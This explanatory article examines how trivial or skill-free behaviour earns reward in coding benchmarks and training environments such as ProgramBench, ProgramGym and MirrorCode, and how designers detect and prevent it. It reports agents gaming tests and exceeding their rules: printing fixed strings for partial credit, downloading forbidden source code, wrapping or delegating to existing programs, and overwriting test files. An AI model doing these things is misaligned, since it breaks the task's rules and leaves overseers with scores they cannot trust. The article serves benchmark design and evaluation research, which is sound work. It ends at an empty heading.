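# Reward without skill: how trivial behaviour scores in coding benchmarks and training environments

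## What does it mean for a reward to have a floor that needs no skill?

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare coding agents, which are language models that run commands, read files and write programs over many steps. Similar tasks are also used to train models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a rule called the reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The term "reward function" also applies when the scores are used for a leaderboard instead of training.

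The reward function for code usually runs the submitted program against a set of tests. Sometimes a program that does none of the requested work still passes some of them. The reward for such a program is the floor, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing how far above the floor it is.

### How tests become a score

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program and its usage documentation. The agent must write source code that builds a program with the same behaviour. It can run the original, correct program, called the reference program, but cannot read its code and has no internet access. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the media converter FFmpeg. Each test gives the agent's program some input and checks whether it behaves as the reference program did, for example by printing the same output, returning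 the same exit code (the number by which a program signals whether it finished normally) or producing the same files on disk. The median task has 770 tests, which are called hidden tests because the agent never sees them.

The tests only sample the program's behaviour, however many there are. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) note in the formal problem statement of *ProgramGym*, a set of 1,648 training environments built on the same kind of task, that a suite covers finitely many inputs, so passing it shows agreement only on those inputs. How much a pass shows therefore depends on which inputs the suite contains.

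There are two usual ways to get from test results to a reward, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define both. Suppose a task has K tests, and let s_k be 1 if the submission passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is the fraction of tests passed:

r = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K

A pass-rate reward equals r, the fraction of tests a submission passes. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise, so a submission that passes 769 of 770 tests gets the same reward as one that does not compile.

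All-or-nothing scoring is closer to what a user of the software wants, and ProgramBench makes it the primary measure. But when Yang and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2026, none of the nine models they ran passed every test on any task, so the scores could not be used to rank them (the benchmark's site has newer results for later models). The benchmark therefore also reports the share of tests passed, but cautions that this share is good only for comparing models with one another, because a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw and the share does not reliably track how much of the program works.

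In training, the zeros do more damage. Take GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. It samples a group of attempts at one problem, 16 in the experiments of Li and colleagues, and gives each attempt an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If a weak model fails at least one test on each of its 16 attempts, an all-or-nothing reward gives every attempt 0, so every r_i equals μ, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes the same tradeoff, in which rewards based only on the final outcome enforce correctness but are severely sparse. A pass-rate reward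 avoids this because an attempt that passes 30% of the tests gets a higher reward than one that passes 10%.

The benefit of pass-rate reward is less clear than the argument for it suggests. Li and colleagues trained several models with and without it and found that it sped up early learning in their main set-up but did not reliably improve the end result. One 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO had a 40.9% chance of solving a problem in one try with pass-rate reward and a 40.6% chance without it. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 44.2% and 46.4%. Designers still use pass-rate reward, and their reason is sensible, but a rule that gives credit for each test separately also gives credit for tests that any program would pass.

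### The floor, and the set of policies behind it

A trivial policy is a fixed behaviour that needs none of the ability under measurement. Submitting an empty answer is one. Printing the word "error" for every input is another. For a stated set Π of trivial policies, the floor is the largest expected reward that any of them earns:

F(Π) = max over π in Π of E[R(π)]

R(π) is the reward for following policy π, and the expectation E averages over the tasks and over any randomness in the policy or the tests. Measuring a floor doesn't require a language model. Someone writes the trivial programs, runs them through the usual grading code, and records the highest average reward.

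An invented example shows the arithmetic. A task has 1,000 tests. Forty of them check only that the program finishes without an error code, so a silent program, which starts, prints nothing and stops, passes those 40. A second program prints the reference program's help text, whatever the input, and then stops normally. It passes the same 40, plus 80 more whose expected output is that help text. Under a pass-rate reward:

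| Set of trivial policies | Tests the best one passes | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Silent program only | 40 of 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Silent program and help-text program | 120 of 1,000 | 0.12 |

Both rows use the same tests and reward function. The floor tripled only because the list of programs tried was different. A floor quoted without its set of policies is therefore incomplete.

Adding a policy to the set can raise the floor but never lower it. A measured floor is therefore a lower bound on what skill-free behaviour could earn, and a low one may only mean that nobody tried the right program. ProgramBench, for example, discards every test that a dummy program (a deliberately useless one) passes. That program then scores zero by construction, but a different useless program may still score above zero. In the invented example, discarding the 40 tests that the silent program passes reduces its score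 to zero, but the help-text program still scores about 0.083 (80 of the remaining 960 tests).

The set of trivial policies cannot grow without limit. A program that happens to contain every correct answer is also a "fixed behaviour", and including it would make the floor equal the best possible score. The definition stays useful because it requires that a trivial policy need none of the measured ability, but applying that condition takes judgement. To copy a help text, for example, an agent has to run the reference program and reproduce what it prints. That takes some ability, but it is very far from rebuilding a database, which is what the task is meant to measure, so most people would call it trivial. People will honestly disagree about borderline cases, so a reported floor should come with a list of the policies it covers.

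F as defined averages the score of a single trivial policy over the whole benchmark. It is also legitimate to pick the best trivial policy separately for each task, but this measures something different. The resulting average is at least as high as F, because the silent program may score best on one task and the constant "error" on another.

In the invented example, all-or-nothing scoring brings the floor to zero because neither program passes all 1,000 tests. But a trivial policy still gets full marks on any task where it satisfies every check. This is why an agent that returns nothing succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work.

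Sometimes designers set the floor on purpose. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a training reward for Python programs that rises in stages: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and then 0.6 + 0.4 · k/T for passing k of T tests. The rationale is that if many failed attempts print nothing, the reward should encourage printing. Under this scheme, a one-line program that prints a single character gets 0.6 on every task, which leaves only 0.4 for passing tests.

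This floor has no settled name. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) calls the score of a blank answer the "empty-submission floor". *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses a "trivial baseline", the score of a file filled entirely with uninformative fallback answers, and rescales its results so that this baseline counts as zero.

### Chance level, weak tests and reward hacking

The most familiar floor is the chance level on a multiple-choice exam. With four options per question, guessing at random earns 0.25 on average. The floor also depends on which policies are considered. If option C is correct 30% of the time, answering C throughout earns 0.30, which is then the floor over both policies. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive behavioural experiments, measured its "chance floor" with a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. Over ten runs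 on each task, the script averaged a composite score of 31.31. Part of that score came from full marks on the component that depends on reaching the end of the experiment, which a script always does if it keeps pressing keys.

The score from random guessing is one kind of floor, but for code it is a poor guide to the others. Random characters almost never compile, so they earn about zero on a programming task, while the silent program in the example earns 0.04 and the help-text program earns 0.12. Someone who checked only the random baseline would wrongly conclude that the reward had no floor.

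Weak tests are a different fault, though the two overlap. A weak test passes code that is nearly right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software projects. The plotting library seaborn mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to two columns of data, x and y. The test covered only the case where both columns lack values in the same rows. One agent's patch cleaned each column separately and raised an error if the two then differed in length. It passed the test, but it breaks when a value is missing from x alone. Producing this patch still took real work, because the agent found the right function, understood the complaint and fixed half of it, whereas an empty patch would have left the fault in place.

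It is therefore useful to ask how little a program must do to pass a bad test. A test that checks only the exit code is weak and also adds to the floor, because both nearly correct programs and useless ones pass it. The seaborn test is weak but adds nothing to the floor. Running a dummy program will therefore expose the exit-code test but not the seaborn test, which needs better test inputs.

Reward hacking, the third related concept, is behaviour in which an agent gets reward by a route the designer did not intend. A floor is a property of the reward function, so it exists even if no agent ever exploits it.

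In one experiment, *Agnostics* (2025) trained a small model to write programs in the language Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for code that ran cleanly but gave a wrong answer. The reward therefore had a floor of about 0.2 from the start, available to any program that printed something and stopped. The hacking came later in training, as the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full credit, and the model often offered a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

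An agent can also earn the floor without hacking. In the invented example, a weak model that runs out of time and submits an unfinished skeleton, with working help text and nothing behind it, scores 0.12. The model exploited nothing, but its score shows no more skill than if it had aimed for 0.12 deliberately. Hacking can also happen where there is no floor. Zhu and colleagues found that in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files with a check that always succeeds. This would work even if the original tests had given an idle program zero.

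Not everyone makes this distinction. In *Avalon-M1*, a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) list "constant-answer floors" as a type of reward hack. This is natural for people auditing a training run, because one of their warning signs was a large cluster of sessions ending at exactly the same score. But that sign appears only after agents have begun to collect the floor. Running a few stub programs through the grader finds the floor before training starts. Zarov and colleagues also adopted this check, with tests asserting that every stub scores approximately zero.

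### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues' *Best Practices* paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for people who build or use benchmarks for agents. The checklist is based on two conditions. Task validity holds when a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the marking indicates that the agent succeeded at the task. If a benchmark fails either condition, its scores can misrepresent the agent's capability.

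The floors in program-reproduction tasks break the second link. A program that prints only its help text has not reproduced SQLite, but it still receives credit. The checklist is written in terms of success and failure, so it does not quite fit a pass rate of 0.12, which is not a claim of success. The natural extension is that partial credit should indicate partial success, which a program with no working function has not achieved.

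τ-bench is harder to place, and the checklist's own treatment of it wavers. Some of its tasks are impossible on purpose. A customer asks to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the correct database afterwards is an untouched one. The paper's introduction cites the do-nothing agent's success on these tasks as a failure of task validity. Its detailed assessment deducts the points under outcome validity instead, because part of the tasks have an empty correct answer, and the score table on the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, accordingly gives τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. The answer turns on what counts as success. If success means an unchanged database, the idle agent did succeed, without the capability, and the task is at fault. If success means recognising the rule and refusing the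 customer, the idle agent failed and the marking missed it. The second reading is closer to what a customer-service benchmark is for, and it puts τ-bench's floor in the same place as the help-text program's.

Benchmark developers can measure and report a floor whichever condition it violates. The checklist includes a separate reporting item for the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, met this item, because it had published the score of a plain search engine.

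## How can a program that only prints its help text pass tests?

Most command-line programs print a usage message when a user types the program's name followed by `--help` or `-h`. The message shows how to call the program, lists its options (also known as flags), and sometimes gives a few examples. It is normally the same whatever data the user has, so anyone who can run the program can copy it. If a benchmark test checks that a rebuilt program prints the right message, a program that only prints the copied text passes. A help-text pass is a test that a program passes in this way, without implementing the function that the message describes.

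ProgramBench is a clear case because it requires reproducing everything a program visibly does, including printing its help text. Its 200 tasks have 248,853 tests in total, ranging from 224 to 14,645 per task.

### How an agent writes the tests

Yang and colleagues used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the tests. Unlike the agents that later attempt the task, it can read the original source code. It runs the original program on inputs it chooses, observes the result, and writes a short Python test that checks whether a rebuilt program does the same. It also reuses the original project's tests if they run the program from outside instead of calling its internal functions. About a fifth of the tests (20.5%) come from the original projects.

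One test for DuckDB, a database, creates a two-row file that gives Alice the value 100 and Bob the value 200. The test has the program import the file and select the names with values above 150, then checks that the output contains "Bob" and not "Alice". A program that only prints DuckDB's help text fails because that text doesn't contain "Bob". A program that always prints "Bob" could in principle pass, but the agent rebuilding DuckDB can't see the tests, so it doesn't know to print that name.

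Yang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting the test-writing agent. A single general prompt produced an average of 27.8 tests per task. In the "decomposed" strategy, six prompts each targeted one kind of behaviour and together produced 51.7. The third strategy, which produced the final suites, uses line coverage, the share of the program's source lines that run at least once during the tests. The agent looks for lines that no test has reached, writes tests to reach them, and measures coverage again. These suites typically contain hundreds of tests and cover 79.7% of the source lines on average.

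Coverage guidance could produce either more help tests or fewer. Code that prints help is easy to reach, so an agent guided by coverage will probably test it early. But once one test has run those lines, another test of the same help page adds no coverage, so the agent has a reason to test other code.

### Which tests a copied message can pass

The six prompts of the decomposed strategy are a useful list of the kinds of behaviour that tests of a command-line program cover. They do not show how many of the final tests cover each kind. In the table below, the middle column summarises the instructions in each prompt, and the last column is an inference about what a program could pass with stored text alone.

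| Prompt | Behaviour it asks for | What stored text can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Flag formats, required and optional arguments, checks on their type | Errors for an unknown flag or a missing argument |
| Configuration | Environment variables, configuration files, which setting takes priority | Very little |
| Help | Output of the help flags, the usage line, help for subcommands | Nearly everything |
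| Input and output | Reading files and typed input, separating results from errors, exit codes, formatting | The exit code and error text of a usage error |
| Subcommands | Running the right subcommand, alternative names, flags for one subcommand or for all | Each subcommand's help page, and the error for an unknown subcommand |
| Terminal interface | Navigation, key bindings, state of the screen, switching between modes | Very little |

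A subcommand is a named operation within a larger program, such as `commit` in the version-control tool Git, and it often has its own help page. The list has no category for version strings, which a program prints in response to `--version`, but an agent can copy them just as easily.

Tests of usage errors are slightly harder to pass. When a user types a flag that does not exist, many programs print a short usage message and stop. They usually send this message to standard error, a separate output channel for error messages, and finish with an exit code other than 0. A test can check both details, so a program that always prints its help on the normal channel and exits with 0 would fail. To pass, the copy has to choose among a few stored responses based on its arguments, which takes only a few more lines of code.

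In the tests that a copy can pass, the agent can guess the input without seeing the test, and the output is fixed because it does not depend on anyone's data. The input is guessable because most command-line programs accept `--help`, and the help message lists the subcommands to try next. The DuckDB test has neither property. To pass it without seeing it, a program must be able to import a table and run a query.

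### From the help flag to a passing test

Suppose an agent has to rebuild an invented program that counts words. It has two subcommands, `count` and `compare`. An agent could collect its help-text passes as follows:

1. It runs the original program with `--help` and saves the text, the exit code and the channel on which the text appeared.
2. The text lists the two subcommands, so the agent runs `count --help` and `compare --help` and saves those responses too. It does the same for `--version` and for a flag that does not exist.
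3. It writes a program that contains the five saved responses and a few conditions that choose among them.
4. The hidden tests run the new program with `--help` and compare its output with the original's. The two match, and the test passes.

The new program cannot count words, but under a pass-rate reward it still earns credit for every test that checks for one of the five responses.

Checking more of the output fixes most weak tests, but it does not catch a program that prints an exact copy of the help text. ProgramBench's automatic checker, for example, flags a test that runs `--help` and looks only at the exit code, and the test-writing agent then has to revise it. The obvious revision is to check the wording. This will fail a program that prints nothing, but a program that has stored the help text would pass even if the test compared every character.

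An exact comparison can even favour a program that only prints the help text over one that works. Programmers often leave the layout of the help message to a library that reads the command-line arguments, and libraries in different languages lay it out differently. A rebuilt program that counts words, but whose library lists the options in another order, would fail a test that the help-only program passes.

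Copying the help text isn't cheating. ProgramBench's instructions forbid agents to look up the source code, analyse the executable with tools such as a disassembler, or submit a wrapper that passes the work to the original program. They explicitly allow agents to run the program with any arguments and observe its behaviour. The help text is part of the behaviour that the agent must reproduce, so an honest, complete rebuild would contain the same text and could print it with identical code.

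An agent also has a good reason to start with the help text even if it is trying to finish the job. The text lists the flags and subcommands, which the agent needs to know before it can explore the rest of the program.

### Why interactive programs are especially exposed

An interactive program takes over the terminal window, keeps redrawing it and responds to single key presses. ProgramBench has 12 tasks in a category named "Terminal Fun & Demos", including cmatrix, which imitates the falling text from the film *The Matrix*, and thokr, a typing test. Other interactive programs, such as the file manager nnn and the Git interface lazygit, are in different categories. Users of these programs care mainly about what happens on the screen, which is also the hardest part to test.

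An ordinary test starts a program, waits for it to stop and reads its output. Many interactive programs will not start without a terminal, so the only commands that work are those that print help, version or error messages. A test can solve this by simulating a terminal, sending key presses and reading the screen, and one of the six prompts calls for such tests. But they are hard to make reliable because the result may depend on timing.

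ProgramBench runs each test on the original program several times and discards any test that does not pass consistently. If an animation places its characters at random, a test that requires one exact screen will fail this check, while a test of the help text will pass it every time. The check is reasonable, since an unreliable test would penalise correct programs. But for a program such as cmatrix, it is likely to remove demanding tests of the animation and leave tests of the help text, along with loose tests that only check whether something appeared.

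Some indirect evidence suggests that the generated tests cover the screen less thoroughly than the command line. Yang and colleagues compared their suites with tests that developers had written for 12 of the programs. For lazygit, a screen-based program, the developers' integration tests ran 74.60% of the source lines and the generated tests ran 62.23%. This is weak evidence, because the generated suite fell even further behind on the typesetting program typst, which is not screen-based. Yang and colleagues also list nnn and the search tool fzf, both interactive, among the programs on which models consistently score well. They describe these as simpler utilities. That simplicity may fully explain the scores, but superficial tests would produce the same pattern.

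### What Cheng's reruns measured

In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), a blog post written shortly after the benchmark's release, Nick Cheng examined the tests for one of these programs, cmatrix. He found that most of them check how the program handles command-line arguments. Very few check the animation, and those only check that something happened. He concluded that a program with correct argument handling and an unsatisfactory animation would score extremely high and might pass every test.

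He then ran the model deepseek-v4-flash 14 times on three of the tasks. The other two were bedtools2, a toolkit for comparing regions of genomes, and doxygen, which generates documentation from source code.

| Task | Share of tests passed in each run |
|---|---|
| cmatrix | 81%, 99%, 99%, 99% |
| bedtools2 | 24%, 16%, 19%, 0%, 23% |
| doxygen | 0%, 34%, 18%, 24%, 23% |

The zeros are runs in which the code did not compile. Easy tests would explain the large difference between cmatrix and the other two tasks, but there are other possible explanations. In one of the four cmatrix runs, the model put the original authors' names at the top of its code, and Cheng suspects that models have memorised the program from their training data. He also wonders whether the company hosting the model reused earlier responses, in which case the three scores of 99% would not be independent. Finally, cmatrix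 is a small program that ProgramBench rates as easy based on its code size and dependencies, so the model may have rebuilt it well.

Cheng's instructions to the agent also make the result harder to interpret. He could not find the original task message, so he wrote his own. It told the agent that if a program gave an error about opening a terminal, the agent should concentrate on testing `--help`, the version and error messages instead of running the program interactively. By Cheng's account, most of the hidden tests check this same surface behaviour. If the agent followed the advice and ignored the animation, the 99% scores would strongly support his criticism. But he does not describe how well the rebuilt animations worked, so the scores don't show whether this happened.

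Cheng did not run a program that prints only stored help text, so his results don't show what such a program would score. He also did not count the tests that check help text, and "command-line arguments" is a much wider category. It includes tests that set the colour or speed of the animation, which a program with only stored text may well fail. His reruns show that cmatrix is an easy task for at least one model, and his reading of the tests suggests that a program could score well on it without a good animation.

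### How many tests this affects

There appears to be no published figure for the share of ProgramBench's tests that check help text, or for the share that a copied help message would pass. Yang and colleagues do not break down the final suites by kind of behaviour or say how many of the 51.7 tests per task in the decomposed strategy came from the help prompt.

The closest available description of the final tests comes from a check for tests that demanded exact numerical results, which a correct program might miss because of rounding. The check covered the suites for five programs where this could happen, including GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules, and PROJ, which converts map coordinates. Those suites mostly test command-line flags, file format handling and text output. This suggests that shallow tests are not confined to interactive programs, since the main purpose of GROMACS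 is simulation. The check does not show what share of tests a program that only prints its help text would pass, because handling a flag or a file format can require a lot of working code.

ProgramGym, which builds on ProgramBench, comes slightly closer to a count. Yang and colleagues (a different Yang) split each original program into modules and assign each module to its own test-writing agent. They label each assignment with whichever of the same six kinds of behaviour apply, and the agent is supposed to target those kinds. Of the 5,918 agents, 4,070 (68.77%) had "help" on their label. Almost all of them had other kinds to cover, since 99.24% were also assigned input and output. The 68.77% is therefore a share of agents, and the share of tests that target help could be very small or fairly large.

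Some of the help tests may be duplicates. By the same numbers, an average of about two and a half agents for each of ProgramGym's 1,648 programs had instructions to test help output. The agents worked in parallel, and the pipeline then merged their tests. It checks that each test passes on the original program, gives a stable result, fails on a program with no meaningful output, and contains no assertion that its checker rejects. None of these checks detects duplicates, so several tests of the same main help page could survive. It is unknown whether this happens often.

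Searching the test files for `--help` and similar flags would roughly count the tests that request help text, but the number that contributes to the floor is how many tests stored text actually passes. That number can be smaller, for instance if a test requests help and then also checks a computed result. It can also be larger, because a test of an unknown flag may accept a copied usage message without ever using the word "help". ProgramBench's tests are public, so anyone could measure how many tests stored text passes by building a program with stored responses for each task and running the tests on it.

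### Whether help tests should count

There are good reasons to keep help tests. People use the help output to learn what a tool can do, and some scripts read it. A rebuilt program that prints the wrong flags, or none, is a worse replacement for the original. Yang and colleagues argue that any stable behaviour an agent can observe is fair to test, because separating meaningful behaviour from accidents of the implementation is too subjective and does not scale to a large benchmark. That argument is weaker for help text, because software can identify most help tests by the flag they use.

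Help tests don't inflate all-or-nothing scores, because a program gets no credit unless it passes every test. Removing them would make the measure worse, since a program with no help output could then count as a complete rebuild.

The objection applies to the pass rate, which weights every test equally. A port of ProgramBench to Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, uses the pass rate directly as the reward, so a test of SQLite's help message counts as much as a test of a complicated database query. The total weight of each kind of test depends on how many the test-writing agent happened to produce, not on a deliberate choice, and help tests are among the easiest to write.

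In an invented example, a program has 25 subcommands, and its suite has one help test and three functional tests for each, making 100 tests. One submission copies all 25 help pages, implements none of the subcommands, and scores 0.25. Another implements eight subcommands correctly but prints no help, so it passes 24 tests and scores 0.24. The first submission scores higher, though hardly anyone who needed the program would prefer it.

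Weighting the six kinds of behaviour equally would not reliably fix this. Help would then make up one sixth of the score, or about 0.17. That is lower than the 0.25 in the invented example, but in a suite where only 5% of the tests concern help, it would more than triple the score a program gets for copying the help text. It would be better to still require programs to pass the help tests for full marks, but to report those tests separately from the partial score. Readers could then see whether a program with a pass rate of 0.25 had a quarter of its functions working or only a complete set of help pages.

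## How can a submission score by handing the work to another program?

In the invented example above, a submission that copied 25 help pages stopped at a score of 0.25, because the other tests needed a program that does more than print help. A submission can pass those tests too if it passes its arguments and input to an existing program and returns that program's output and exit code. Such a submission is called a wrapper, and a test passed this way is a wrapper pass. In ProgramBench, the obvious program to wrap is the reference program, which the agent has in its container.

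### Why no test input exposes a wrapper

Let f(x) be everything the reference program visibly does on input x, and g(x) the same for the submission. A test with input x_k checks whether

g(x_k) = f(x_k)

A wrapper gets its answer by running the original program, f, while a faithful rebuild computes the answer with its own code. Both return f(x) for every input x, so no choice of test inputs will make one pass and the other fail.

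Adding functional tests lowers the pass rate of a program that prints only help text, but a wrapper around the original program passes the extra tests too. ProgramBench discards tests that a dummy program passes, but this filter can't be extended to wrappers. Every test in the suite is built to pass on the original program, so discarding the tests that a wrapper passes would leave none.

Yang and colleagues test only behaviour so that an agent can choose its own language, algorithms and file layout. Tests of the source code would have to assume a particular program structure. However, testing only behaviour also allows a submission that has no implementation of its own and hands the work to another program.

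A wrapper around the original program can earn nearly as much reward as a correct reference solution. It might fail a few tests over details, for instance if the original prints its own file name in error messages. Unlike a program that prints only help text, a good wrapper can also earn an all-or-nothing reward.

Wrapping takes some skill. The agent has to find a program that does the job, connect the inputs and outputs, and produce something that builds. A weak model might fail at this. But the effort hardly depends on how hard the task is. The programs in ProgramBench range from 212 lines of code to about 2.7 million, and a wrapper for the largest need not be much longer than a wrapper for the smallest. A wrapper's score therefore gives almost no information about the agent's ability to build software.

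Counting wrappers among the trivial policies is not very useful when measuring a floor. If the original program is available during grading and nothing prevents its use, a wrapper can get the maximum score, so no submission can score above the floor. Designers have instead tried to stop wrappers from earning credit, either by catching the agents that submit them or by making the wrappers fail.

### ProgramBench's attempt to catch violations

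Yang and colleagues report that wrappers appeared infrequently in early trial runs, which had few restrictions. Agents also looked for the original source code. Claude Opus 4.5, working on a terminal journal application, identified the project and downloaded its code from GitHub. Agents typically recognised a project from its help output, so the help text can lead them to the source code as well as earn help-text passes.

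The first response was to leave internet access on, forbid these shortcuts in the instructions, and look for violations afterwards. Nine language-model judges, three instances each of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the full command history of each attempt. Each judge looked for source lookup and wrapping, and the panel flagged a task if at least five judges found a violation of either kind.

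The panel flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. For the first three models, source lookup accounted for 79 to 95% of the flags, which leaves 5 to 21% for wrapping. Wrapping would therefore affect at most about 8% of any one model's tasks (21% of Sonnet's 36%), unless many attempts involved both violations.

That low figure may not hold in other settings. An agent that can download the source has little reason to write a wrapper, so wrapping could become more common once downloading is impossible. Zarov and colleagues saw a similar shift while training agents on a different set of tasks, which involved fixing software bugs. After they removed the fixes from the version history inside the sandbox, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a reward of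 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

### How far the judges agreed

Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of judge pairs that gave the same verdict, averaged over tasks, and P_e is the share expected if the judges had given verdicts at random in the same overall proportions. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Over the 786 tasks the panel judged, κ was 0.57, which is conventionally called moderate agreement.

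Suppose a fifth of all individual verdicts were "violation", which is close to the average flag rate over the four models. Two judges would then agree by chance on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of tasks, and a κ of 0.57 would mean they actually agreed on about 86%. That is much better than chance but poor for a procedure that disqualifies submissions.

The judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks for the three models with high flag rates. This looks worse than the kappa because a single dissent among the nine judges counts as disagreement. GPT 5 mini had the lowest rate of disagreement, 16%, and also the lowest kappa, 0.16. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and it is less informative for this model because violations were so rare that judges would nearly always have agreed by chance.

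The judges disagreed mostly about what counts as source lookup. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code of third-party libraries that the package manager had stored on the machine. Five judges called this a violation, and four called it legitimate because the libraries were not the project itself. On another task, the same model read the project's published programming documentation online. Four judges flagged this and five did not, so it was not counted as a violation.

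Judges have less room for this kind of dispute when a submission wraps the original program, so they may have been better at identifying wrappers than the pooled kappa suggests. Yang and colleagues do not give a separate kappa for wrapping. Kappa also measures only agreement, and all nine judges could agree on a wrong verdict.

### Why ProgramBench chose prevention

Yang and colleagues gave up on detection partly because the judging was unreliable and partly because more capable models found ways around each prohibition, for example by getting the source through a package manager instead of directly from GitHub. The rules were also hard to write. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on FFmpeg, it went back and forth on whether it was allowed to download a library in the same repository as FFmpeg's own code. The team decided that blocking the internet was simpler and more rigorous than judging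 such cases.

Even with the internet blocked, an agent can wrap the program it already has, so ProgramBench removes the original before grading. It computes the original executable's hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and deletes every file with the same hash. A submission that depends on one of those files then fails its tests. According to Yang and colleagues, this step fully mitigates wrapping.

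The hash check guarantees that no exact copy of the original is present during grading, but a submission could still hand its work to a different program with the same function, which would have a different hash. Two other measures reduce this risk. The agent has no internet access, so it cannot install another copy of the tool, and the container holds general build tools but nothing installed for the particular task.

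The instructions still forbid wrapping. They warn the agent that an automated judge will disqualify violations and that its record will appear on an online "wall of shame". Yang and colleagues keep this text mainly because agents might otherwise waste steps on actions that can't succeed.

Instructions alone would be a weak defence, partly because an agent can lose them during a long task. When the record of its work nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the software running the agent often replaces the record with a summary (compaction). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these summaries keep three ProgramBench rules, which forbid copying the original, using the internet, and deriving the submission from the original or wrapping it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth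 omitted 1.93, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

Models differed widely in how many rules their summaries omitted, with GPT-5.3-Codex averaging 2.73 per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 averaging 0.51. But forgetting does not explain why agents started to break the rules, because the violations in these runs began before the first compaction, when the full instructions were still in context. Salle and colleagues also left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of their ProgramBench results because most of its runs contained reward hacks. This exclusion does not show how many runs used wrappers, but it suggests that a written prohibition does little to restrain some models.

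Detection is still a useful second line of defence. ProgramBench's all-or-nothing measure also requires that a submission has no cheating flag. Yang and colleagues (a different Yang), who developed ProgramGym, apply the same rule when they test their models on ProgramBench. Records of past attempts also let outsiders measure the damage from a loophole that nobody anticipated. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends sharing transcripts for this reason and cites SWE-bench, where some agents found the finished repair in a project's version history. The public logs let others assess the effect on the leaderboard. According to ProgramBench's developers, fewer than 1% of the solutions in each of the 20 most recent submissions used the loophole.

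### Grading where the original is absent

MirrorCode, a benchmark described by the research institute Epoch AI, also asks agents to rebuild existing programs. It scores the agent's code in a separate sandbox that never contained the original program, so a call to the original fails. ProgramBench has to identify which files to delete, whereas MirrorCode's scoring sandbox contains only what the designers put there and what they copied across.

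Epoch AI also tested its defences by instructing agents to cheat to get a high score, and none succeeded with the current set-up. This is better evidence than the absence of violations in ordinary runs, where agents may not have tried to cheat. A stronger agent might still find a route that the tested agents missed.

Removing the original program from the sandbox does not stop a model from copying it from memory, since models have probably seen the source code of many open-source programs during training. A submission copied this way is not a wrapper, because it does the work itself and runs without the original. Epoch AI screens its programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation does not seem to explain all of the success.

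### Delegation when the task is to build from scratch

Some tasks give the agent no reference program to wrap, but the sandbox may contain other software that can do the work. Zarov and colleagues encountered this while training Avalon-M1 on a family of environments where the agent must build a whole system, such as a database engine, a C compiler or an emulator. Each environment fixes the programming language and grades the result on hidden cases.

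The first example found was a data server nominally written in Rust whose main function started a server written in Python. The designers had intended to run submissions in a jail, which limits the files and programs a process can reach. But the jail had never worked in that sandbox, and the grader had silently run submissions without it.

Other submissions delegated different amounts of work. A C compiler produced programs that called gcc, an established compiler. A Python version of the version-control tool Git used an existing utility only to merge two sets of changes. A Markdown parser in Go contained a renamed copy of a library from the Go installation. Because that parser did not call another program, restricting which programs it could start would not have prevented the copying.

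Whether such a submission deserves credit depends on what the task is meant to measure. If the agent wrote the Python server itself, it built a working server and avoided only the requirement to use Rust. ProgramBench, which accepts any language, might have accepted that server. The compiler that called gcc would fail under either set of rules, because it left out the work the task was about. The Git example is harder to judge, since most of the program may have been genuine.

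Zarov and colleagues merged fixes for delegation in 15 environment repositories, in a training run that covered 147 environments, so the problem extended beyond a single badly built task. The number of attempts that delegated their work can't be inferred from this count, because a repository counts once whether one agent did so or hundreds did.

To look for reward hacks, the researchers took the three best sessions in each environment, reconstructed the submitted program from the record of edits, and checked what it did. This method works well for wrappers because a successful one tends to score among the best, so a few careful inspections can find it.

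### Checking the source and the build

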